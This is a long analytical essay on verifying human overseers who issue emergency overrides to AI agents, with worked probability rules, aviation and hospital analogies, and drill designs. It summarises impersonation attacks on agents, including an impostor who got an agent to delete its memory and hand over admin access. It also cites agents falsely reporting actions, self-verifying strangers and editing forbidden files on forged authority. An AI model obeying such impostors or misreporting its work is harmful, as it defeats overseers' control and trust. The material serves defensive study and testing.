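The automatic response has to be reversible and cause little disruption, because it will nearly always affect someone who has mistyped. Holding a large payment until a colleague has looked at it might delay it by 15 minutes. If one alarm in 390 is real, that adds up to about 97 hours of delay per real alarm, which is worth accepting to stop a $400,000 theft. Deleting data or locking every account could do serious damage the first time someone mistypes. Sending armed police can be dangerous too, so a person should make that decision.

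Only another overseer can lift the restriction that a duress code triggers, so the company needs to choose that person beforehand. The Federal Trade Commission's staff quoted an Illinois study which found that most police agencies could not receive an automatic message from a cash machine, so even a working signal might have reached nobody. Hamilton's police describe a more ordinary failure, in which the alarm company calls an out-of-date number or a phone switched off for the night.

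The company should name a responder and a deputy for every hour the agent can make payments, and keep their numbers current. The responder can check door records or a camera, or discreetly ask a receptionist whether the overseer has a visitor. Unless these checks show that she is safe, the responder should call the police without waiting for proof of a crime, and tell them what is known and that the signal may be accidental.

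The responder should phone the overseer only if the company makes the same call after every large override, whichever code she used. A robber then couldn't tell from the call which code she had entered. She could answer with an ordinary phrase agreed on beforehand as a warning, but that gives her one more thing to remember while he listens.

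## Handling an override when the overseer cannot be verified

Some genuine overseers will be unable to prove who they are, however good the credentials. An overseer who needs any two of three credentials fails about 2.8% of the time on the earlier estimate, and a fire that keeps her out of the office may leave her with none of them. If the agent refuses and offers no alternative, she can proceed only by bypassing the check. The operator therefore needs a fallback that gives her less power than a normal override, and more slowly.

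### The fallback procedure

Suppose an engineer wants an agent to push a repair to a failing payment system without the usual second signature, and her login fails. The software around the agent, not the model, should then do the following:

1. Refuse the override for now and put the affected task in its safe state.
2. Make an out-of-band check, such as a call to her registered number.
3. Alert a second overseer, who can approve the request or give the order himself.
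4. If either of them confirms it, grant the narrowest power that would deal with the emergency, for a short time, and only for actions that somebody can reverse.
5. Log the request, the checks and everything the agent did with the power.
6. Have someone who took no part in the decision review it the next working day.

If nobody confirms the request, the agent continues to refuse any irreversible action. The operator can let it take a few reversible actions, agreed in advance, after a waiting period.

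Pausing the task limits the damage during the checks, whoever sent the request. But a failed override then works as a stop command, so a saboteur could halt the agent by failing the checks on purpose. The software should pause only that task, and only when the request comes through a channel that outsiders cannot reach. An agent that protects people, like the ward monitor, should keep running.

A phone call is a quick check that most impostors will fail. The software must ignore any number given in the request, and probably any number registered in the past week, because an intruder may have changed the number on the account. An unanswered call is harder to interpret. If 80% of genuine overseers answer and 4% of impostors do, an answer is 20 times as likely from a genuine overseer as from an impostor, as in the earlier example. Silence is nearly 5 times as likely from an impostor, which would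 raise the chance that the sender is one from 20% to about 55%. That seems reasonable if the sender was typing a moment ago, but not if an emergency such as a fire has separated her from her phone.

The second overseer can look at the payment system himself and ask why the repair can't wait. The main risk is that he approves without looking. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of actions within seconds. A person asked to approve each action would soon do so by reflex, so requests to a second overseer have to be rare.

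Approval prompts also have to be specific. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues against prompts that ask only "allow this action?", because approvers can't see what authority they are granting. They should see the exact operation and its target, the data involved, and the sources that influenced the request. A prompt such as "Install this repair on payment server 3, for an unverified sender, after reading an outside email" would make most people pause.

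*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a design in which an agent cannot start a multi-person approval. This prevents a faulty agent from sending plausible requests until an approver gives in. If an agent notices a real emergency at night, however, it can only wake someone up.

HL7, a standards body for health data, lists several scopes for emergency access: a single entry in a record, a single patient, a login session covering several patients, or a whole site. The engineer's equivalents might range from one repair on one server to every server the company owns. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes releasing only the health records relevant to an emergency backed by verified evidence. For the agent, that evidence could be a monitor showing which servers are down.

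A narrow grant also needs less proof. The urgent override in the earlier calculation needed a likelihood ratio of 100. If the grant's limits make obeying an impostor only ten times as bad as refusing a genuine overseer, the required ratio falls to 10, and an answered call with a ratio of 20 is enough.

A temporary grant of power can be too narrow. If the repair needs a second server, the engineer has to start again, and the approver gets another request. If the power expires halfway through, the agent may leave the system half repaired. Expiry should block new actions but let the agent finish or undo the current one, unless the second overseer stops it sooner. The fallback should never grant powers that have no safe version, such as releasing a confidential file.

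Emergency overrides need their own credentials, which the agent can't access. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) has a human operator sign each override with a key that agents can't use, and every use raises an alert and leaves a permanent record. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) goes further by limiting emergency accounts to requesting temporary access, which several people must approve. This protects against account theft but makes the fallback useless when no approvers are available.

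### How long to wait

If nobody answers, waiting may still expose an impostor. The real overseer might see an alert on her phone and deny sending the request, or a colleague might notice something odd. But if the sender is genuine, waiting prolongs the emergency.

Let *p* be the chance that the sender is an impostor, and *h* the chance that one more minute exposes an impostor. Let *L* be the loss from obeying an impostor, and *c* the harm that each minute of delay does to a genuine overseer. Another minute saves *L* only if the sender is an impostor and the minute exposes him, so its expected gain is *p* × *h* × *L*. It costs *c* only if the sender is genuine. Waiting therefore pays while:

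*p* × *h* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

If *p* = 0.2, *h* = 0.1, *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 10, the first minute of waiting has an expected gain of 20 and an expected harm of 8, so waiting is worthwhile. The gain then shrinks, because each minute that passes without exposing an impostor is evidence that the sender is genuine. By Bayes' rule, each such minute multiplies the odds of an impostor, *p*/(1 − *p*), by 1 − *h*.

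The odds start at 0.25, and waiting pays while they exceed *c*/(*hL*), which is 0.1. They are 0.108 after eight minutes and 0.097 after nine, so waiting pays for about nine minutes. By then the chance of an impostor has fallen from 20% to about 9%. The general formula is:

minutes to wait = ln[*phL* / ((1 − *p*)*c*)] / −ln(1 − *h*)

The table changes one number at a time and rounds up to whole minutes.

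| Change | Minutes to wait |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| *p* = 0.05 | 0 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 22 |
| *h* = 0.02 | 0 |
| *h* = 0.5 | 4 |
| *L* = 300 | 0 |
| *L* = 10,000 | 31 |
| *c* = 1 | 31 |
| *c* = 20 | 3 |

The wait can be zero either because the sender is probably genuine, as when *p* is 0.05, or because waiting is unlikely to reveal anything, as when *h* is 0.02. In the second case, the sender is still as suspect as before.

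The rule compares obeying now with obeying later but omits the option of refusing. In the main example, obeying at once has an expected loss of 200. Waiting nine minutes and then obeying has an expected loss of about 150, with 77 from impostors who go undetected and 72 from the delay. Refusing adds a loss of 8 for every minute the emergency lasts, so it is the best choice if somebody can fix the payment system another way within about 19 minutes.

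Limiting the power granted can work better than all three options. If a narrow grant reduces *L* to 300 and still lets a genuine engineer fix the problem, the expected loss from obeying at once is only 60.

The calculation also assumes, often wrongly, that an impostor is equally likely to be exposed in every minute. Suppose a colleague will arrive in 12 minutes and would recognise 90% of impostors. Until then *h* is zero, so software applying the rule minute by minute would stop waiting immediately. Over the full 12 minutes, however, the expected benefit of waiting is 180 (0.2 × 0.9 × 1,000) and the expected harm from the delay is 96 (0.8 × 10 × 12), so the software should wait for her.

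An impostor can exploit the rule by writing at four in the morning, when *h* is low, or by trying every night until one attempt outlasts the wait. Waiting alone should therefore unlock only reversible actions, and an unexplained failed attempt should make the next one harder.

### A door that opens on silence

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required airliner cockpit doors that could resist gunfire and forced entry, but the cabin crew still needed a way in if the pilots collapsed. Designers therefore had to decide what should happen when nobody in the cockpit answered a request to enter.

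BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of France's air accident investigators on the Germanwings crash, describes how the Airbus A320's cockpit door responds when the pilots cannot verify who is asking to enter. Typing an emergency code on the keypad outside sounds a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds. If nobody inside reacts, the door unlocks for five seconds. A pilot who suspects a hijacker can refuse entry by moving a switch to "lock", which also disables the keypad for five minutes, and can repeat this without limit.

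On Germanwings flight 9525, the threat came from the co-pilot, who was inside the cockpit. The captain left the cockpit during the cruise, and within half a minute the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. He kept the door locked and ignored calls, knocking and finally violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit a mountainside less than 11 minutes after the captain left, killing all 150 people on board.

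The cockpit recording does not establish that the co-pilot refused the emergency code. The only buzz during the descent lasted about a second, and BEA concludes that it was most probably a routine request to enter. But the code could not have let the captain in against the co-pilot's will, because the co-pilot needed only to move the switch to keep the door locked.

Outside checks also failed. Air traffic controllers called the aircraft 11 times on three frequencies, and the French air defence system called three more times, but nobody answered. A fighter jet took off seven minutes after the crash. People can learn from an unanswered call that something is wrong and still have no way to act. This is a good reason to put the agent in its safe state before calling anybody, although an aircraft in flight has no equivalent state.

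In 2012, keeping the captain out of the cockpit probably helped to save a JetBlue flight. He had the right entry code but was unfit to fly. He had begun to talk incoherently about religion and told the first officer that they were not going to Las Vegas, their destination. When he went to the lavatory, the first officer brought an off-duty captain into the cockpit. The original captain came back and tried to enter his code, but passengers restrained him on the first officer's orders, and the flight landed safely in Texas.

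BEA considered fingerprint readers, a key for the departing pilot to carry, and moving the door so that the lavatory was on the cockpit side. It recommended none of them, reasoning that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides" and that attacks from the cabin were a greater threat than a pilot's suicide. It also found that each change would weaken security or add cost for little benefit.

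If the second overseer doesn't respond to a request to confirm an override, the agent should treat the override as refused. A cockpit door unlocks when the pilots don't respond to someone entering the emergency code, because everyone on board would die if the pilots were unconscious and nobody could get in, and because outsiders should not know the code. Leaving an agent paused is rarely that dangerous, and an impostor can easily send the override while the second overseer is asleep.

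Nobody should be able to veto a command to stop the agent. An overseer's refusal of any other command needs limits too, or one hostile overseer could block every repair. The refusal could expire after an hour, or two other overseers could overrule it together.

Three days after the Germanwings crash, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. BEA, the French air accident investigator, saw real benefits in this rule, since a flight attendant could open the door and her presence might interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrow train of thought. But the rule also lets another person into the cockpit, and she might be a threat herself. A second person also cannot always prevent a crash. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately flew his aircraft into the ground, and the co-pilot beside him could not stop him.

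Two-person approval of overrides has the same weakness if the second person can only watch. That person needs the power to withhold the override and to revoke it while the agent is using it.

### When the exception becomes routine

Hospitals have long experience with emergency overrides. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may need a record she has no permission to open, so many systems have a "break-glass" function, named after the glass over a fire alarm. It opens the record at once and relies on logs and later review to deter misuse.

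In some hospitals this exception became an ordinary way to work. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined one hospital's access logs and found its exceptions "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". The log was too large, and the reasons in it too uninformative, to audit for misuse. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites Norwegian figures in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, had authorised themselves to open records. They opened the records of about half of 100,000 patients this way.

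Emergency access to Australia's national health record is much rarer, but people still use it when they don't need it. The Australian National Audit Office found that emergency access made up about 0.1% of all access in March 2019, or 205 uses. The patient had set access controls in only 8.2% of cases, so in the rest there was nothing to override. The agency that runs the system asked healthcare providers to explain every use, and some never replied.

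By 2022, healthcare providers were using the emergency access function in Australia's My Health Record system 6,557 times a year. Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, surveyed 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies that had all used it that year. The OAIC's *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system* reports that 65% of those that answered the question said they had not used it. Fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Among those that kept their own records of emergency use, all but one had apparently missed some uses.

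More than 63% of respondents chose no reason that matched the emergency rule, but only 5% gave no lawful reason at all. Others had the patient's consent, or did not know that anyone in their organisation had used the function. Convenience and ignorance seem to explain more of these answers than snooping does, although organisations that don't read their logs would miss much of it.

Hospitals have a similar problem with automated medicine cabinets. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on them, describes nurses overriding the pharmacist's check because of queues or confusion about the rules. One suggested remedy is for doctors to write prescriptions on time, so nurses have less need to override.

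An operator should treat frequent use of the fallback as a fault in the normal route. If engineers use the fallback every week because replacement security keys take two weeks to arrive, supplying keys faster will help more than reminding engineers to use the normal route.

A company with 20 overseers should have few enough cases for someone to read every one, which is an advantage over a hospital. The reviewer should work from the automatic log and ask the overseer, through her registered channel, whether she made the request. If she did not, the company has learned that an impostor got in. Reviews can do harm if they focus on finding someone to blame, since a frightened overseer may then avoid the fallback when she needs it.

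### Delays that nobody can hurry

A call or a second approval is little help if a robber controls everyone involved. Pharmacies have a different defence, the time-delay safe, which stays locked for a set time after someone starts to open it. CVS Health's *Preventing pharmacy diversion with time delay safes* (2019) points out that the delay "cannot be overridden", so threatening the pharmacist does not open the safe any sooner.

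Robberies have fallen sharply where pharmacies installed these safes. The Ontario Pharmacists Association's *Time delay Safes in Community Pharmacies* (2023) reports a 76% fall in the robbery rate across 1,400 Walgreens stores and a 70% fall at CVS stores in Indianapolis. The Alberta College of Pharmacy, a regulator, reports a 94% fall in British Columbia. It counted three pharmacy robberies in Calgary by late September 2023, compared with 58 in all of 2022 and 89 in 2021. In Toronto, Blue Line's *Time delayed safes for securing narcotics now fully implemented* (2024) reports ten robberies so far that year, down from 60 at the same point a year earlier.

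These are simple before-and-after figures, many of them from chains that bought the safes or regulators that required them. Arrests may explain part of the fall, and some robbers may have moved to other targets. Still, the drops were so large and occurred in so many places that the safes probably contributed.

Given this evidence, user1's rule that a design should never leave an attacker a slower path looks too strict, at least for shops. A pharmacist interviewed by the Alberta College of Pharmacy had worried that an armed robber would stay and become violent, until he saw the results elsewhere. The Ontario Pharmacists Association lists the same concern and cites Edmonton's police in reply.

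But a shop is a risky place for a robber to wait. Customers come in, cameras record him, and staff may already have raised an alarm, so *h* is high. Someone holding an overseer in her own flat can easily wait an hour. The safes also work largely by deterring robbers who know about them beforehand. If a kidnapper learns of the delay only after taking a hostage, it may just lengthen her ordeal.

Phones use delays to guard against thieves who have learned the owner's passcode. Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* explains that, away from familiar places, changing the account password requires a face or fingerprint scan, an hour's wait and then another scan. The hour gives the owner time to mark the phone as lost. A thief who forced her to give the first scan would have to keep her with him for an hour to get the second.

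This protection also delays genuine users. The University System of New Hampshire's *Security Delays with Stolen Device Protection* warns that people may have to wait an hour before ordinary troubleshooting, and that even removing a work account from the mail app can trigger the delay. With location services off, the delay applies everywhere, even in familiar places. An overseer in an emergency may well be somewhere unfamiliar, so the delay would slow her down when she needs to act quickly.

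Long delays suit orders to an agent that are rarely urgent but would do great harm if misused, such as adding an overseer, registering a new phone or permanently raising a payment limit. They don't suit urgent work such as repairing a failing system. Planning can make delays less disruptive. In Drug Topics' *Walgreens installs time delayed safes deter robberies*, a manager describes fitting the safe's delay into the pharmacy's normal workflow so that customers hardly notice it. A finance team could likewise schedule large payments a day in advance.

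### The overseer who left everything on her desk

A fire alarm empties an office, and an overseer leaves her key and phone on her desk. The payment system then starts to fail. She borrows a colleague's phone, which gives her access to the company chat but not to her own account, and asks the agent to move payments to a backup site.

The software refuses, lets the agent finish the current batch of payments and pauses the task. It calls her registered number, but the building is empty and no one answers. It also alerts the second overseer, who works in another city. At 3:04 he reads the request and checks the monitors, which show that payments are failing and that the fire alarm is real. He orders the move himself, for one hour, and it is complete by 3:06.

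An agent that cannot verify who sent an override can treat the message as a tip and judge the requested action on its merits, which is often easier than identifying a frantic stranger. A clever impostor could still talk the agent into something harmful, so it should rely on monitoring data rather than the sender's account. The next day, a reviewer calls the overseer to confirm that she sent the request.

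If he had been asleep, the software could have used the waiting rule, provided the move was on the list of reversible actions. With *p* at 55% and *L* at 300, it would have waited about 13 minutes if it hadn't accounted for the fire alarm. The alarm explains the unanswered call, so *p* should be lower and the wait shorter.

### The overseer who passes every check drunk

An on-call engineer at a wedding has had several drinks when an alert arrives at eleven at night. She has her key and phone with her, so she logs in correctly and orders the agent to skip the tests and install a fix on every server.

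When a drunk overseer logs in as herself, the identity check passes. A waiting rule doesn't help either, because there is no impostor to expose and she won't be sober for hours. Any override that could do serious damage should need a second approval, whoever asks and however sober they seem. The agent shouldn't try to judge from her typing whether she is drunk. A small, reversible override can go ahead on her login alone, though the company will have to accept that the agent will occasionally carry out a foolish one.

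The second overseer calls her, hears her slurring and refuses. He then installs the repair on one server to see whether it works, or wakes the deputy. As on the JetBlue flight, the priority is to have another qualified person take over, which he can arrange without proving that she is drunk.

He may also suspend her power to give overrides until morning. An intruder with his login could use this to shut out a sober overseer, so the suspension should end automatically and two other overseers should be able to lift it sooner. The suspension must never affect her ability to stop the agent.

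The engineer would have done better to hand over her duty before the first drink, but people often don't when they have something to lose. The Germanwings co-pilot hid his illness from his employer. The BEA lists as possible reasons his probable fear of losing his right to fly and his lack of insurance against lost income. An engineer has much less at stake, but she too may keep quiet if handing over means lost pay or an awkward conversation with her manager. A company can remove most of these deterrents by letting her swap shifts with a single message and no explanation.

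### When the second overseer is threatened too

The earlier defence against a coerced override relied on an approver whom the robber could not reach. Suppose instead that he is holding the finance manager at her home while an accomplice threatens her usual approver, and he wants the agent to pay him $400,000. Both overseers log in correctly, answer their phones and say that everything is fine.

Either of them can still use a duress code, but the company shouldn't count on two terrified people remembering one.

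The robber's plan depends on knowing who will approve the payment. If the software instead picks one of five possible approvers at random, his accomplice has only a one in five chance of being with the right person. The choice must stay the same for the rest of the day, even if the manager cancels and starts again, because five attempts with a new draw each time would raise that chance to 67%. However, all five people have to be reachable, and a genuine payment may have to wait for the slowest of them.

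A fixed limit covers the case where he guesses correctly. The software could hold any payment above $50,000 to a new account until the next working day, when someone at the company's bank must also confirm it. None of the company's overseers could shorten the hold or raise the limit that day. Some genuine urgent payments to new suppliers would miss their deadlines. Most companies could accept that, but perhaps not one that pays ransoms or buys emergency medical supplies.

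The hold might still lead the robber to keep both hostages overnight. Publicising it should deter some robbers, as the pharmacies' experience suggests, and because the bank must also confirm, a robber who keeps the hostages may still not get the money. But a robber may not believe this, or may hope to coach the manager through the bank's call.

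## Testing overseers and agents before an emergency

Much of the reasoning so far depends on guesses, such as the 70% chance that a frightened overseer enters her code correctly. Real emergencies are too rare to provide measurements, so a company has to simulate them. It can measure false rejection through drills with genuine overseers and false acceptance through authorised impersonation tests.

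### Drills for overseers

A drill should start without warning, because an overseer who knows the date will have her key ready. Suppose a test copy of the payments agent starts deleting dummy invoices at 3:10 a.m. The person running the drill phones the overseer on call, who has two minutes to stop the agent. If it is still running after that, she has failed the drill. This applies even if she was delayed by an app update rather than falsely rejected, because the invoices are deleted either way. The company should count every failure and record its cause, including cases where the overseer never found the login page, which a count of failed logins would miss.

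The drills should vary in ways that real emergencies do:

- Some should happen at night or at weekends.
- The overseer should sometimes have to use a borrowed phone or a laptop she has never seen.
- Her usual device should sometimes be missing. The caller can tell her that someone has stolen her phone and that she can't use it from now on.
- She can wear thick gloves to imitate an injured hand, or run up two flights of stairs first so that her hands shake.

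When a company can run only a few drills, combining these conditions is better than testing them one by one. An overseer who can stop the agent at night, on a borrowed phone and out of breath can presumably stop it from her desk. If she fails, the company can repeat the drill, removing one difficulty at a time until it finds the cause.

Override drills should use a test copy of the agent with no access to real money. Some stop drills should halt the real agent, because the copy may have a different list of stop phrases or different paired phones. Halting the real agent interrupts its work for a few minutes.

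Overseers should agree in advance to take part in drills without being told the dates, and nobody should have to take part while driving. Everyone also needs a phrase that is used only when a real emergency has begun. Hawaii's false missile alert started with an unannounced drill whose recorded message included the words "this is not a drill", and one employee believed it. A company running drills should never stage a robbery, and it should warn the police and the alarm company before any drill that involves a duress code.

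Drills probably understate how often an agent would reject genuine commands in an emergency, since nobody in a drill is as frightened as in a real attack. Drills also give overseers practice, so an overseer's first drill after a long gap is the best guide to how she would perform in an emergency.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose every overseer passes. If the chance of failing a drill is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent drills in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

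(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. The table gives exact values and shows how much a single failure raises the bound.

| Drills | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
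| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

It takes about 300 drills without a failure, or about 470 with one, to show that the false rejection rate is below 1%. A company that drills each of its 20 overseers every three months would need nearly four years to run 300 drills. By then it would have changed its phones, its staff and probably the agent.

Even 300 drills may provide less evidence than they seem to, because drills with the same person are not independent. An overseer who keeps her key in the wrong drawer will probably fail repeatedly. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of drills by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of drills per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's results. With 15 drills per person and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 drills are equivalent to only about 79 independent ones, and the upper bound on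 the failure rate is 3.7%.

A small team can't show that its false rejection rate is low, but it can detect a very high rate with a few drills. If overseers fail verification 30% of the time, ten drills have a 97% chance of including at least one failure. At a failure rate of 10% the chance is 65%, and at 1% it is 10%. Ten drills would probably have exposed the problem in the OpenClaw inbox incident, where nobody knew the stop phrase.

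Timing each drill also shows how close overseers come to failing. If all ten stop the agent but most need more than 100 of their 120 seconds, a list of passes would not show how little time they had left. The team can test the software separately with a script that sends 300 stop commands overnight, and use the drills to find human problems.

A company can use the same arithmetic to decide how many failed drills should trigger a policy revision. The earlier estimate was that an overseer who needs any two of three credentials fails 2.8% of the time. A company that runs 40 override drills a year has a 3% chance of seeing four or more failures if the true rate is 3%, but an 87% chance if it is 15%. Four failures in a year are therefore good evidence that the credentials work worse than planned.

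### Impersonation on every channel

The company measures false acceptance by asking someone to pose as an overseer and give the agent orders. The tester needs written permission, a list of what they may attempt, and a harmless target, such as a test copy whose spending limit protects no real money.

Testers should try every route by which an order can reach the agent or the people who approve its requests. For most agents, these include group and private chats, email, the help desk that resets logins, other agents, and documents the agent reads. Testers should also phone the second overseer to see whether he hangs up and calls the registered number. As with drills, the company shouldn't punish people who fall for a test, or they will hide the next mistake.

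Each impersonation test needs a matching test in which a real overseer gives the same order in the same words. Otherwise, an agent that refuses everyone would get a perfect score.

The 3/*n* rule applies to each channel separately, and only to the kind of impersonation that the tester tried. Real impostors choose their own methods and can try several. If each of 50 approaches has an independent 2% chance of working, an impostor who tries them all has a 64% chance of getting in. A company should therefore treat any successful impersonation in testing as a flaw to fix, even if the average success rate is low.

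### An impostor and a person in distress

Shapira and colleagues describe an impersonation test in which an agent cooperated with the impersonator in one channel and refused in another. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents misbehave on the chat service Discord. One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's permanent user ID had not changed and refused to cooperate.

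The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation or its suspicions. It accepted the researcher as its owner, apparently because of the name and tone. It complied with orders to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and instructions, and reassign administrative access.

The deletion and the change of administrator were far more serious than the shutdown. A company that had tested only the first channel would have recorded a pass.

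Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord. But these agents could edit their own instruction files, so an impostor who got past the check once could tell the agent to change the ID. The ID is safer in software that the agent can't modify.

In another episode, a researcher got the same agent to give way without claiming to be its owner. The agent had published a post naming six researchers, including this one, without their consent, and the researcher told it how upset they were. It apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected each offer as inadequate, and the agent conceded more each time. It deleted researchers' names from its memory files and eventually agreed to leave the server. It also told other users more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but kept answering when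 someone new wrote.

The agent did refuse to delete its whole memory file. After more than an hour, its owner stepped in and told the agent that the server was its own and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone. The agent immediately agreed to stay.

This case is harder than the impersonation because the complaint was justified. An agent should correct a real mistake no matter who asks, and removing one name would have corrected this one. Leaving the server would have affected people who had no part in the dispute, so the agent needed an order from an overseer before doing that. The owner's rescue is only partly reassuring, because in the other episode the agent mistook an impostor for the same owner.

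These are single cases involving one agent. They show that such failures can happen but are very weak evidence of how often they do, and Shapira and colleagues say that they did not set out to estimate failure rates.

### How often agents obey false authority

Recent experiments suggest that stronger models usually resist a mere claim of authority. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers pressed seven models to change the email address on an account. The rules allowed this only if the system reported that the customer had passed an identity check. Five of the models never made the change without a valid check, in 960 conversations each, and they acted on at least 98% of requests from customers who had passed.

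If the conversations were independent, 960 without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.3%. But they all came from thirty variations on one scenario, so the uncertainty is larger.

Two small models made opposite errors. Ministral 3B made the requested change in 36% of the conversations in which a customer without valid verification claimed authority. Ministral 8B rarely obeyed such customers, but it refused half of the verified ones. In a fifth of the verified cases, Ministral 8B said it had made the change when it hadn't. If an agent did the same with a stop command, the overseer could walk away while the agent was still running. The software that controls the agent should therefore confirm that it has stopped.

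More capable models sometimes act on forged permission. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested three of them on software repairs that required editing a file the rules put off limits. A message then falsely claimed that someone in charge had authorised the edit. Claude Fable 5.1 edited the file in none of 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in two of 18, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in one of 14. These samples are too small to rank the models, and even Fable's result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

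An agent may also be more likely to give in during a conversation than in a fixed test. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on customer-support tasks that included an urgent "VIP" refund, a caller claiming to be a manager, and a genuine customer who passed verification. The models failed 4.0% of the time without an active user and 16.9% of the time when a simulated user took part. Impersonation tests should therefore let the tester reply and try again.

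Repeating one test many times is a poor substitute for running different tests. In a part of the study with eight models, the agents passed a single run of these tasks 94.6% of the time and all five runs 87.0% of the time. If the runs had been independent, the agents would have passed all five about 76% of the time, so failures evidently clustered in particular combinations of model and task.

The evidence on urgency is weaker. In *Same Intent, Different Actions*, Kim (2026) gave three Qwen3 models the same harmful requests in six Korean wordings. Urgent wording led to unsafe actions in 5.8%, 10.3% and 15.4% of the three models' runs, compared with 0%, 1.9% and 5.1% for neutral wording. But the urgent version also told the models to skip the usual checks. Without that instruction, urgency still produced more unsafe actions in all three models, but the differences were not statistically significant.

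Urgent wording also affected harmless requests. The two smaller models completed more of them, but the largest model's completion rate fell from 55% to 30%. An agent might therefore become less useful to a genuine overseer in a hurry, which is a good reason to use urgent wording in the genuine half of each test.

Resistance to authority seems to be improving. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) cites a benchmark of 22 models in which advanced models followed an authoritative false claim on at most 11% of questions, compared with 80% for an older model. But that benchmark tested answers to questions, and Basta and colleagues found that models that readily gave up correct answers could still enforce an identity rule perfectly.

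None of these experiments involved an emergency stop, so a company still has to test its own agent. But the results suggest that a model performs much better when something else has already checked who is asking.

### Where the identity check should run

The platform (the software that connects the agent to its users and tools) should check identity and give the model the result. It can compare a permanent user ID or a device's cryptographic key with a stored record. A model that sees only text has to infer authority from names, tone and distress, all of which an impostor can fake.

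*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of OpenClaw and three related platforms. None of them gave the model the sender's permanent ID or permissions. One kept a permanent ID internally but dropped it before the message reached the model. The omission is deliberate in OpenClaw, whose developers design for a single trusted operator, but it doesn't suit a company with 20 overseers and thousands of customers.

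The protocols that link agents to tools may not fill the gap either. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that the widely used Model Context Protocol deliberately leaves identity out of its scope.

Siu and colleagues then measured how much this information helps. They wrote 135 pairs of scenarios with the same request but different authority behind it. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client list to a colleague, and the memo's author is either a verified employee or an unverified outsider. A model passes a pair only if it acts in the authorized version and refuses in the unauthorized one, so a model that always obeys or always refuses scores zero.

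| What the platform does | Pairs passed, average of ten models |
|---|---|
| Passes on only the text | 5.8% |
| Also states who wrote the content and what the session may do | 49% |
| Also blocks every unauthorised action | 63% |

The last figure was calculated from the earlier runs, assuming a perfect block. For requests hidden in documents, such a block would need to trace each action to the text that caused it, which is difficult.

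Information about authority mainly helped the models refuse unauthorised requests, raising the refusal rate from 40% to 86%. The models completed only about 61% to 63% of authorised requests with or without it. In a sample of 500 failures to complete authorised requests, 22% were refusals because the material was sensitive, and in 12% the model claimed that some permission was missing when the platform had not said so. Part of the shortfall arose because the test cut models off after five turns, and leaving those cases out raises completion to 67%. Siu and colleagues tested models from spring 2026, and later ones may do better.

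A failure rate of a third would be far too high for emergency commands, and a platform that only blocks bad actions can't fix it. The remedy is to keep the model out of the decision wherever possible. As soon as the platform has verified the overseer, it can stop an agent by cutting off its tools, or lift a payment limit by changing a number in the payment software. The model needs to comply only for the work that follows, such as preparing the payment.

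The agent's records also have to preserve the result of the check. Agents shorten their records as they work, and *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that the summaries often kept a claim of authorisation but dropped the warning that nobody had verified it. Models that read these summaries approved risky actions far more readily. Yue's instruction to wait was lost in a similar way. The platform should store the sender's status in a separate field that the model can read but not rewrite, and reattach it to each request.

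The model must not be able to upgrade that status either. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) describes models that correctly rejected a stranger's claim to be their developer, but then wrote a quiz for the stranger, marked the answers and declared the claim verified, even though knowing a lot about a system doesn't prove who someone is.

A correct identity label can still mislead a model that trusts it too broadly. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) found that proving displayed identities were genuine increased harm on every platform tested, because it made the names more persuasive. Requiring a check before each action improved results on most measures. The platform should therefore state both who a person is and what they may currently order, and enforce those limits itself.

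Enforcement also protects against forged labels, because a model misled by one still can't act on it if the platform controls the tools. Siu and colleagues put false statements of identity or permission into documents, and the models followed them in 25 of 300 runs.

### A sample policy for a payments agent

This policy is for a company with 20 overseers and an agent that pays invoices of up to $5,000. The threshold is the lowest acceptable likelihood ratio, assuming that half of urgent requests come from impostors. All the numbers are illustrative.

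| Command | Credential | Threshold | Fallback | Drill | Revise if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or stop | Paired phone or button on site, with no code | None beyond access to the channel | A colleague stops it, or a 30-minute timer does | Every overseer each quarter, sometimes at night on another overseer's paired phone | A stop takes over 10 seconds, or an outsider triggers one |
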